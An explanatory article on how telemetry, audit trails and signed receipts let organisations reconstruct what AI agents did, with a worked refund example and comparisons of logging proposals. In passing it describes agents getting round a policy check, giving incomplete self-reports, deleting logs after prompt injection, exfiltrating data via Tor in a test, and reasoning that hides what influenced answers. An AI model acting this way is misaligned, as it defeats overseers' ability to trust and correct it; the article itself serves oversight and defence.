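# Telemetry, receipts and audit trails: how organisations and AI systems reconstruct what they did

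## What telemetry, receipts and audit trails are

Telemetry, audit trails and receipts are records of what a computer system, or an organisation that works through computer systems, has done. Telemetry is the stream of measurements and event records that a running system emits automatically, mostly for the engineers who operate it. An audit trail is a set of event records that someone keeps and protects so that a reviewer can later reconstruct and check what was done. A receipt is a signed statement that a particular action took place or a particular record was made, given to another party who can then prove it without the operator's help. These records matter most when something has gone wrong or two parties disagree, and nobody was watching at the time.

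AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools, make that situation more likely because they act faster than a person can follow. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether the agent followed policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper argues that nobody could answer these questions with confidence for most agent systems now in use.

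### Ledgers, flight recorders and security logs

The idea is much older than computing. An accounting ledger lists transactions in order, and each entry refers to an invoice or a voucher, so an auditor who never saw the sale can trace a figure in the accounts to its source document. The accounting sense survives in technical usage. ATIS's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from a telecommunications industry body, gives as one meaning the records that a system generates in response to accounting operations. Aviation contributed a recorder that runs on every flight and stores instrument readings and cockpit sound in a casing that can survive a crash.

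Computer security adopted both habits. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US standards agency written when offices used modems, defines an event as any action that happens on a computer system, such as logging in or opening a file. An event record should give the time, the user ID, the program or command that started the event, and the result. The handbook compares an audit trail to an insurance policy, which an organisation maintains but hopes not to need. It adds that administrators can also use the trail day to day to spot intruders and faults.

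One of its sample logs shows why "who" is the difficult field. On 27 January somebody logs in as root, the administrator account with power over the whole machine, and a minute later the log records a reboot "by root". That entry identifies only the account, which anyone with the password could have used. The next morning a user with the ID user1 switches to root's powers, and 42 seconds later the machine reboots again. The command and the powers are the same as the day before, but this entry includes user1's ID, which helps identify the person responsible.

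### How an agent works

An agent's records correspond to its parts. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, starts with the model, which takes in text, produces text and keeps no memory between calls. The model can only request a tool call. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs the tool calls, returns the results and determines when to stop. (Some engineers reserve "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, while many products use "harness" for everything except the model.) Tools give the agent access to outside resources such as databases, web search, file systems and a mail service. The context is all the text the model receives at a given step, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.

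In the email case, the harness first sends the model the employee's request and a list of available tools. The model returns a structured request to look up a customer. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the email has gone out. The model retains nothing between calls, so it has no record of the run. If someone asks it the next day why it sent the email, it will generate a new answer from whatever context the harness supplies. Any reliable record must have been written at the time by the harness, the tool or the service the tool called.

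### Records for operators and records for reviewers

Most software already records a great deal of data about its operation. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* divides this telemetry into metrics, logs and traces. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common way to emit such data. Metrics are numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate. A log is a series of timestamped messages, which usually lack context such as where in the program a call came from. A trace supplies that context by following a single request through every component it touches. Each timed step is called a span. When somebody loads a web page, the gateway, the backend service and the database each contribute a span, so an engineer can see which was slow.

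For agents, the project maintains a draft standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. When an application invokes an agent, the span must record the type of operation and the model's provider. It should also record the names of the agent and the model where these are available, and the draft recommends counting input and output tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The agent's instructions and the messages it received are opt-in. An operator who keeps the defaults therefore learns that the email agent ran, which model it used, how long it took and roughly what it cost. This is enough to investigate a timeout, but the operator can't tell from it whether the email gave away a secret, because the data includes neither the customer record nor the email.

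A transcript is the ordered record of one agent run, including the text the agent read and wrote. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the transcript. Anthropic also calls this a trace, but engineers use that word for a record of linked timings. A reader can use a transcript to follow the run step by step, but it can still mislead them about what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with the announcement that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, so someone has to check there.

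An audit trail may draw on all of this material, but the record has to be adequate to count as one. NIST's glossary entry *audit trail* collects several definitions. The loosest requires only a record of who has accessed a system and what they did there. A stricter one requires a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events leading to an operation, from inception to result. Whether a record is sufficient depends on what the reviewer will want to know, so a company cannot settle it by counting log entries. An engineer can use a line of output as telemetry this week and a reviewer can use it as evidence next year, provided that somebody chose to keep it and nobody has been able to tamper with it.

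### Hashes, signatures and receipts

Tampering is a practical worry because intruders and insiders both have strong reasons to edit the logs that recorded what they did. Nearly every defence against it uses the same two cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct two different documents that share a hash. If a reviewer records a log's hash on Monday and computes it again on Friday, comparing the two shows whether the log has been altered. The comparison does not prevent alterations or show what they were, and it fails if the person who edits the log can also replace the reviewer's record of the hash.

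A digital signature is made with a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these data. NIST suggested signatures and write-once storage as ways to protect logs. Nian and colleagues rank signed records above records protected only by hashes, because an outsider can verify a signature without relying on the system that produced the record. Neither hashes nor signatures guarantee that a record is true. A system can put a valid signature on a false entry, and a thief who copies the private key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's.

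Signed receipts are useful between parties who may not trust each other. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published on its standards track in June, describes one way to use them. An issuer submits a signed statement about a product to a separate service. The service checks that the submission meets its policy, enters the statement in a ledger and issues a receipt. The IETF document compares this to notarisation. A notary's stamp is evidence that somebody presented a document on a certain day, but the contents may still be wrong, and the same is true of a statement with a receipt. In the email case, a signed receipt from an outside mail service would give the company evidence, independent of its own logs, that the email was sent. The recipient could also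 hold a copy, and would no longer depend on the company's willingness to search.

### What changes with agents

An ordinary program mostly follows its code, which a reviewer can read. An agent chooses its next step as it goes, often over a long run, so a record of its main actions can leave out important details. In Nian and colleagues' extended version of their example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewords it, and a human approves the new version. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, a reviewer cannot tell whether the task was straightforward or the agent successfully got round the policy.

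Rerunning the task is a poor substitute for the missing entries. Engineers often diagnose ordinary software by giving it the same input and watching the fault recur, but an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. By the same reasoning, an engineer who reruns a failed task once has a 25% chance of seeing it fail again. Some models accept a seed, a number that fixes part of the randomness, but OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result. The environment will usually be different too, because the agent changed it during the first run. A rerun can show that an agent is capable of a mistake, but records from the original run are needed to establish whether it made that mistake then.

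Agents also pass authority to one another. In Hugging Face's account, a sub-agent takes on part of a task, reasons independently and may call further sub-agents. The agent that called it need not know how it works inside, which is convenient for builders but makes responsibility harder to assign. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple example in which agent A asks agent B to delete a file, B deletes it, and it is unclear who is accountable. Like the record of the reboot "by root", a log of B's action alone would show the executor but not who was behind the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls for recording the chain of delegation as it stood at the time of each call, not just the final token, which is the digital pass presented by the last agent in the chain. Current tools fall short of this. Even the runtime monitor that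 Nian and colleagues use to show that good logging is feasible captures only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain above them.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people use loosely. Accountability is the goal, met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do that. Auditing is the work of reconstructing a system's behaviour from the evidence and checking it. If a system is not auditable, even excellent auditors cannot determine whether it complied.

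Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. A defensible verdict, they argue, has five parts, written V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*): the action, its context, the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, the component or chain responsible, and the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. If any part is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. For example, if a rule requires the user's prior approval for a certain tool but the system never records approvals, the result can be "undecidable" as well as "comply" or "violate", and more log entries of the same kind will not change that. For the same reason, they argue that good dashboards are not enough, since a dashboard can display every prompt and every tool name and still lack the approval field.

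Part of the claim is true by definition. If accountability means that an auditor can reach a verdict from the record, it requires an adequate record. The everyday meaning is wider, and a court or a contract can make a company liable for what its agent did even if nobody works out how the agent came to do it. The substantial part of the argument is that the builder of the system settles in advance much of what a later inquiry can find, because an investigator can gather and compare whatever evidence survives but cannot add a field that the system never captured. Whether an adequate record leads to consequences for anyone depends on who has the power to act on it.

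Nian and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their position paper. They do not formally prove that their five elements are complete, and they have not carried out a full audit, from evidence to verdict, of any deployed system. Their framework also covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. They say this excludes a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, which is very close to the complaint in their opening example. A complete, signed record would give the company the email, the query behind it and the name of whoever approved it, but someone would still have to read the email and judge whether it disclosed too much.

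## Deciding what to record

An agent's developers have to decide what to record before they know which incident the records will be needed to explain. It helps to start with the questions a reviewer is likely to ask: who acted, on whose authority, with what information, under which version and settings, and with what effect.

Take an invented furniture shop that lets an agent handle returns. A customer who bought ten chairs at 240 dollars each sends one back with a paper slip. The agent reads a scan of the slip, looks up the order and asks the payment service for a refund. The shop's rules require a member of staff to approve any refund above 200 dollars. The customer is due 240 dollars and receives 2,400. When the accountant looks into it a week later, the log for the run has three lines:

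```
09:14:02  refund-agent  read_document  ok
09:14:05  refund-agent  get_order      ok
09:16:40  refund-agent  issue_refund   ok
```

Every line is true, and at least three explanations fit. The document tool may have misread "1 chair" on the slip as "10 chairs". Somebody may have edited the agent's instructions to make it refund the whole order. Or the agent may have asked for 240 dollars, and the staff member who approved the refund typed in the order total instead. Each explanation calls for a different repair and points to a different person. The two-and-a-half-minute pause before the payment could be someone considering the approval, a slow payment service or a failed first attempt.

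Two measures from Nian and colleagues help explain how a log like this can pass inspection. Action coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of fields a reviewer can recover, out of those needed to reconstruct each recorded action. The refund involved four relevant actions, and the log has all but the approval, so coverage is 75%. Suppose the reviewer needs five fields for each action: the time, the account, the tool, the arguments and the data that came back. The log has the first three, so fidelity is 60%. Neither figure would look disastrous on a dashboard. The missing fields contain every quantity and price in the case, so a reviewer can find the payment in the log but can't recover what the agent asked for.

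### From questions to fields

The table below turns the five questions into fields and fills them in for the refund.

| Question | Fields | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Identifiers for the agent, the run and the event; the time; any person who stepped in | Agent 7, run 5521, 09:16:40; staff member 12 |
| On whose authority? | The person or process that asked; the permission used; the rule applied; any approval | The customer's return request; access to refunds up to 5,000 dollars; the 200-dollar rule; an approval at 09:16:31 |
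| With what information? | Original documents; tool results as returned; all text the model received | The scanned slip; the document tool's text; the order; the instructions |
| Under which version and settings? | Model, instructions, tool definitions, harness, sampling settings, permissions | The model release that answered; version 14 of the instructions; the refund limit in force |
| With what effect? | Arguments; result; the receiving service's own reference; errors and refusals | A payment of 2,400 dollars, with its transaction number |

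Identity and authority need separate fields because the right agent can still make a payment that exceeds what anyone allowed. The account name in the thin log is not enough to show which copy of the agent acted, since a busy shop may run dozens of copies under one account. Each record therefore needs one identifier for the copy and another for the run.

The record should let the reviewer read the information that the model read. It needs to include the text that the document tool returned as well as the scan, because a misreading happens when the tool turns the scan into text. It also needs to include the order as the database returned it at 09:14:05, because the order will have a refund on it by the time the accountant repeats the query.

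OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model that the application requested and the model that answered. Its examples are "gpt-4" for the first and "gpt-4-0613", a more specific release, for the second. An operator who keeps only the requested name cannot tell later whether the provider had moved that name to a newer release. The field that names the provider may also be wrong, because the recording software fills it in from the information it has, and a service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format may pass them to another company's model.

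The effect is whatever changed outside the agent. The last "ok" in the thin log means only that a tool call returned without an error. If the log includes the payment service's transaction number, the shop can look up the payment in that service's own records and find the amount and the receiving account.

A builder can test a field list on paper before launch by checking whether the fields would show if the agent had followed each of its rules. One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, the rule "staff must approve any refund above 200 dollars before payment" needs the amount, the decision, the approver's identity and the times of both the approval and the payment. A record with "approved: yes" but no time can't show that the approval came before the payment. The builder can also count the share of rules that can be checked, though a gap in one rule about payments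 may matter more than full coverage of ten rules about greetings.

### Refused and failed attempts

The thin log contains only actions that succeeded. As in the email case, an earlier refusal can change what the final action means. If the payment service refused a full-order refund and the agent tried again under a different reason code, the 2,400-dollar refund looks much less like a simple mistake.

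*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which every record gives one of five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. Escalated means that the agent's request went to a person or to an agent with more authority. A denial can also carry standard reason codes, such as a missing permission or a repeated request. A timeout should have its own value because the result is still unknown. For example, a payment service may have paid a refund but failed to reply in time, and an agent that treats this as an ordinary failure and tries again may pay the refund twice.

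The timing of the record also matters. Sharif's first version, from March 2026, allowed a system to write everything down afterwards, which left no evidence that the agent had to pass a policy check before acting. The August revision requires the system to record a denied or escalated decision before the action would have run. Systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk must also record the authorisation before any action that changes something outside the agent, and Sharif expects a second record of the result.

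Under this arrangement, "success" in the earlier record means the agent had permission to proceed, while in the later record it means the action worked. Anyone who counts successful refunds without checking each record's phase will count a single refund twice.

Missing entries are harder to interpret than refusals. If the record contains no approval, perhaps nobody gave one, or perhaps the software never logged it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of how many phases of a run the record covers cannot by itself tell these cases apart. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but regard the measurement problem as open. The shop can at least record when a check finds that no approval is needed. An entry such as "Approval not required, amount below 200 dollars" takes up little space and lets the reviewer see that the check took place.

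### Approvals and changes

A ticked box records very little about who approved something, what they approved and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives human decisions the same standing as technical events. Its format has separate entries for approvals, waivers of a normal control, and attestations, such as a statement that a licence permits the use of a dataset. Each entry records who owns the decision, the reasons for it, what it covers, any limits on it and the supporting documents.

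They mostly have in mind decisions such as releasing a model. For a single refund, the reasons may fit on one line, but the reviewer will also want to know what the approver saw and changed. Sharif's escalation record can include a hash of the material the approver received. The override record holds an identifier for the person, the reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. For privacy, Sharif recommends a role or a pseudonym in place of a name. If five people share the role "returns desk", the shop must keep a separate list of who held it that morning, or it will know only which account gave the approval.

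How carefully somebody approved an action is harder to record. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital where an AI assistant drafts visit notes and patients with abnormal test results get their follow-up late. Investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits, but a clinician may have left a draft unchanged because it was right or because they hadn't read it. The shop could record when the approval screen opened and when the member of staff clicked. A gap of two seconds would suggest that they didn't compare the amount with the slip, though a longer gap wouldn't prove that they did.

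Some problems originate before the run in which they appear. In another scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's mortgage assistant has been live for months when a customer complains that it recommended an unsuitable product. The bank needs to know which model version, prompt template and settings the assistant was using on the day of the recommendation, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, they write, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They want organisations to treat prompts, search indexes, tool descriptions and safety rules as versioned assets, with a record of who changed each one and when.

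Permissions belong on the same list. If the shop had raised the agent's refund limit from 500 to 5,000 dollars the week before, that change would be part of the explanation, because the old limit would have stopped the payment. The agent's software version number may not reflect the change, since somebody can edit a limit or a prompt without releasing new software. Sharif recommends storing a hash of the configuration at the start of each session. Comparing hashes would show that the configuration had changed but not how, so the shop also has to keep the text of every version.

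### What the full record separates

With these fields in place, the three explanations for the refund leave three different records.

| Recorded item | Misread document | Changed prompt | Wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the slip | 1 chair | 1 chair | 1 chair |
| Text from the document tool | 10 chairs | 1 chair | 1 chair |
| Order from the database | 10 chairs at 240 dollars | 10 chairs at 240 dollars | 10 chairs at 240 dollars |
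| Instructions in force | Version 14: refund the items returned | Version 15, edited the evening before: refund the order total | Version 14: refund the items returned |
| Amount the agent requested | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars | 240 dollars |
| Staff decision | Approved | Approved | Changed to 2,400 dollars and approved |
| Payment | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars |

A reviewer can read down each column to the first entry that isn't what it should be. If the document is at fault, that entry is in the second row, where the tool's text doesn't match the scan. The changed prompt appears in the fourth row, and the reviewer can use the date of the edit to find who made it. In the last column the agent did its job, but only the amount in its original request shows this.

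Staff also approved 2,400 dollars in the first two columns, so the safeguard failed to catch the error there, though it did not introduce it. Whether the approver deserves criticism depends on what the screen showed. The order total would have matched the proposed refund and looked reassuring, but if the screen showed the slip, the approver had a fair chance of noticing the error.

Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail shows the sequence of events, but not whether one caused another. Version 15 came into force the evening before the bad refund, but the agent might have refunded 2,400 dollars under version 14 too, perhaps because it misunderstood the order. The reviewer strongly suspects version 15 but needs a test to find out whether it caused the refund.

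### Published field lists

General guidance for developers of agents tends to recommend a broad record that includes inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. It often adds the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The list is sensible, but it doesn't specify field names, which fields are compulsory, or whether to store the content itself or only a hash. More detailed proposals differ on these points.

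| Question | Sharif | Ojewale and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent, software version and session, all required | System and actor | Provider and model |
| On whose authority | Rule applied and human override, both optional | Approvals, waivers and attestations, with owner and reasons | No dedicated field |
| With what information | Hashes only | Hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs | Full messages, if the operator opts in |
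| Version and settings | Model name optional; configuration hash recommended | Model, prompt template, sampling settings, deployment | Requested and answering model, sampling settings, seed |
| With what effect | Required outcome, including denials | Response metadata, triggered safeguards, incidents | Errors and reasons for stopping; tool results if the operator opts in |
| Changes over time | A configuration-change record | Configuration and rollout changes, with approvals | Only the settings of each call |

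Each list is most useful for checking a different explanation of the refund. OpenTelemetry's conventions would preserve the text "10 chairs" as the document tool returned it, provided that recording of message content was switched on. Ojewale and colleagues' format would show the edit to the prompt and who authorised it. Sharif's would show that a person had overridden the agent.

Each would leave gaps elsewhere. Nian and colleagues object that Ojewale and colleagues' format records the life of a model, from training to monitoring, but omits the tool calls, retries and delegations that make up an agent's run. This is mostly fair. The format does log model requests and responses and changes to tool settings, but it has no event type for individual tool calls, so it would probably not record the misread slip.

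Sharif's list was written for agents and covers much more of the run, but it keeps raw inputs, outputs and tool parameters out of the trail for privacy reasons. A reader can't work out from a hash of the document tool's response whether the response listed one chair or ten, and can only use the hash to confirm that a copy kept elsewhere is genuine. The format lets an operator link such a copy to the trail but doesn't require one. The override record includes the agent's original action, but if that action also holds only a hash of its parameters, as an ordinary tool call does, the reviewer will see that somebody changed the refund but not that it had been 240 dollars. The format also has no dedicated field for the customer or employee the agent was working for.

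None of these is a settled standard. Sharif's document is an internet-draft by a single author at the company CyberSecAI. The IETF has not adopted it, though a buyer could easily be misled by the IETF's name at the top and the intended status of standards track. Its preamble allows people to cite it only as work in progress, and it expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Ojewale and colleagues offer a research proposal with a small open-source library, which they describe as a proof of concept and not a full governance platform.

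OpenTelemetry has the most momentum, but the names it defines are still changing. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers of the old pages to a separate repository for generative AI. Wang (2026), on the blog of the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June and reports that the conventions were still marked as in development, with no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider.

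After a field is renamed, reviewers who search under the new name will miss the older records without any warning. OpenTelemetry also told existing software to keep emitting the old names by default, so two components of one system may use different names for the same field on the same day. An operator who adopts the conventions should therefore store the format version with every record.

### Recording a run or rerunning it

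Storing only the inputs and settings may not be enough to reconstruct what an agent did, because running it again can produce a different result. One reason is that at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different word early on can lead to a different tool call.

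Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the most likely token every time, but a hosted service may still give different output. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the rounding enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. By the time of the rerun, the provider may also have retired the model, or the shop may have updated its document tool.

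The safer course is to record everything the run received from outside the harness's own code. For the refund, this means every model response, every tool result and the staff member's decision, along with the clock readings and random numbers the harness used. An engineer can then play the run back using the stored responses instead of live ones, without calling a model or moving money. If the harness is the same version, it will follow the original path, and the engineer can see whether ordinary code changed the amount unexpectedly before it reached the payment service.

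Fresh reruns help show what the agent would have done under different instructions, which playback cannot do. The engineer takes the stored context from the refund and runs the model many times with each of versions 14 and 15 of the instructions, keeping everything else the same. The tools return their stored results, and a dummy replaces the payment service. Suppose the model asks for 2,400 dollars in 97 of 100 runs under version 15 and in 2 of 100 under version 14. That would be strong evidence that the edit mattered, even if no rerun matches the original word for word. This comparison requires a record of the exact context and both versions of the instructions.

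An engineer who reruns the refund twenty times and sees 240 dollars each time has not shown that the agent never requested 2,400. If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs in one run in twenty, the chance of missing it in twenty reruns is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes 59 reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

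Even with a full recording, the reviewer has to infer some things. As Nian and colleagues point out, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The refund followed both the slip and the order lookup, but the trace doesn't show which of them supplied the figure. Sharif's format links each tool response to the call that produced it, but has no standard link from a later call to the responses the agent used. A shop can leave the reviewer less to infer by requiring the refund tool to take the quantity and the unit price as separate arguments, each with a reference to the record it came from. The model fills in those references, so they may be wrong, but the reviewer can check them against the stored results.

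### Recorded reasoning and the "why" field

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer or act, which makes it an obvious candidate for a field called "why". Sharif's decision record has optional fields for a hash of this reasoning, a confidence score and the number of alternatives the agent considered. The text is worth recording, but it may not give the model's real reasons, and researchers have tested whether it does.

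Anthropic's researchers ran the best-known experiment, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or a copy of the answer in the question's metadata. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged using the hint in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not evidence of completeness.

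The design is persuasive because the researchers added the hints themselves and so knew what had changed the answer. It is a weaker guide to agents because the hints were easy to use. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to finish it.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, made the clues complicated enough that a model had to reason through them. The chains of thought then almost always showed that reasoning. Both sets of results come from 2025 models on artificial tasks, so the percentages do not carry over to a current agent handling refunds. The distinction between influences a model must reason through and those that can affect its answer without written reasoning seems more likely to hold for later models.

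In the refund case, the chain of thought may reveal some causes of the error and omit others. If it contains "10 chairs × 240 dollars = 2,400 dollars", the reviewer has a good lead to the misread slip and can confirm it against the document tool's output. If it contains only the judgement that a full refund is appropriate, the edited instructions may have produced that judgement without being mentioned, so the reviewer can't rule out version 15 just because the reasoning omits it. The reviewer should be equally cautious about a confidence score or a count of alternatives if the model supplied it.

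Customers of hosted models often cannot store the full reasoning, because they can keep only what the provider returns. In 2025, OpenAI's API returned summaries of its models' reasoning and, on request, an encrypted copy that customers could send back in a later call but could not read. Anthropic returned summaries for its Claude 4 models, although it had returned the reasoning itself for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Summarising is another step at which a reason can be lost, so the record should label a summary as such and name the model it came from. Operators that run open-weight models on their own machines can keep every token of the reasoning.

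A customer using a hosted model may also receive a count of reasoning tokens, which OpenTelemetry's conventions have covered since v1.41, according to Greptime. The count is useful for understanding the bill. The shop might learn from it that the agent generated 900 reasoning tokens before asking for 2,400 dollars, but not whether any of them mentioned the number of chairs.

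## Where records are made and how they are joined

Evidence explaining the refund would come from at least four programs: the harness, the document tool, the approval screen and the payment service. Each is a capture point, a place where the system writes a record. A builder needs capture points that cover one another's gaps, and a way for a reviewer to match their records afterwards.

### Five capture points

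Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to free some disk space on a company server. The agent writes and runs a script that deletes a folder of old files after copying some of them to a cloud storage service. The agent then reports that it has removed temporary files.

That report is the model's own account, and it leaves out the upload. The harness has the text of the script, because the agent wrote it through a tool call, but its record of the result contains only what the script printed. A gateway, a separate program that passes tool calls on to outside services, has no record of the upload if the script connected to the storage service directly. The server's operating system can log every deletion and connection if somebody has turned that logging on, but it links them to an account and a process, not to the engineer's request. The storage service records what arrived and which key authorised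 it.

| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own account | Stated aims and reasons | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong | The agent, and anyone whose text reaches the model |
| Harness | Context, tool calls, results, retries, approvals | What happens inside tools and scripts | The operator; the agent, if it can write to the harness's files |
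| Gateway | Arguments, policy decisions and responses | The model's reasoning; calls that take another route | The operator; the agent, if it can change the gateway's settings |
| Host and network | Processes, file changes, connections, data volumes | The purpose of an action; usually the content of encrypted traffic | The operator; an agent with administrator rights |
| Receiving service | Requests that arrived, the credential used, the resulting change | Attempts blocked earlier; the reasons for a request | The service's owner; the operator, if customers can change the logging settings |

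*AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, combines records from two places. One AWS product logs the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and another, CloudTrail, logs the requests that reach AWS's own services. A customer still has to check the settings, because CloudTrail doesn't log uploads of individual files by default.

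A network record can be useful even when nobody can read the traffic. Infosecurity Magazine describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that obscures where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

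The receiving service's records are usually the hardest of the five for the agent or its operator to alter, but the operator may still control what the service keeps. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, customers can't disable the collection of activity data, but they can disable the audit logs in Purview, the product where their reviewers would read them. A reviewer who relies on a service's records should also ask for the history of its logging settings.

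### Keeping the agent away from its log

An agent that can edit its own log may damage it by accident. The disk-space agent could delete the log folder because it was large and old. A hostile instruction hidden in a document (prompt injection) could also lead it to delete the evidence of what it had done. The program that writes the log should therefore run under a different account, preferably on another machine, so that the agent can submit new entries but can't change or delete old ones.

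The agent still affects what the log contains, because it chooses the text of its tool calls. If the log is plain text, an argument that contains a line break followed by "approved by staff member 12" will look like a separate entry. A structured format such as JSON stores the line break as part of the argument, so the false approval stays inside the field where the agent put it. AWS also recommends structured logs, mainly because people can search them.

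AWS's list of standard fields includes a "decision rationale". If the model supplies it, this is no more reliable than any other recorded reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer should decide whether to allow an action and record that decision, along with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. Evidence that the action was permitted then doesn't depend on the model's account.

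### The cost of checking every call

Nian and colleagues give figures for how much such a layer slows an agent down, taken from Aegis, a gateway that some of them built. Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks. It stops each tool call before it runs, extracts all the text from its arguments, scans the text for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record containing the arguments, the output and the decision.

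Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls had an added delay of 23.1 milliseconds or less. At the median, a run with 50 tool calls would take about 0.4 seconds longer. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Any wait for a human reviewer would add to the delay.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that the researchers had selected, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At 10,000 calls a day, that rate would mean 120 mistaken interruptions. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. For record-keeping, the delay matters more than these results, because a gateway can record a call properly even when it misclassifies the risk.

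The same group also looked for signs that public agent code is unready for auditing. They ran their own scanner, Agent Audit, on six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, which analyses code without running it, reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

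That is plausible, but the scan counted 617 possible security problems and did not measure record-keeping. A tool can accept dangerous input and still log all of it. The findings also need checking by hand, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with a later version of the scanner, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately grants to its extensions. That rate may not apply to the six projects.

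### Following one task across services

When several components keep records, a reviewer needs to know which entries belong to the same task. Matching entries by time fails when tasks overlap. Distributed tracing solves this by giving each task an identifier that travels with it between components.

Suppose the furniture shop has another agent that moves delivery dates, and it needs to change a booking with a courier. The trace builds up as follows:

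1. The shop's harness generates a trace identifier, a random number so long that two tasks will almost never share one. It opens the first span, which covers the whole task and has an identifier of its own.
2. For each model call or tool call, the harness opens a child span. This has the same trace identifier, a new span identifier and the identifier of its parent span.
3. When the harness contacts the courier, it puts the trace identifier and the current span identifier in a header, a labelled field sent with the request. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard fixes the format, so software from different vendors can read it.
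4. The courier's service opens its own span under the same trace identifier and names the shop's span as the parent. It passes the identifiers on to any service that it calls in turn.
5. Each component sends its finished spans to a collector, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

The result might look like this, with times in seconds after 10:00:00 on the clock of whichever machine recorded the span:

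| Span | Parent | Recorded by | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: move delivery | None | Shop | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| B: model call | A | Shop | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| C: request to courier | A | Shop | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| D: change booking | C | Courier | 1.9 | 4.5 |

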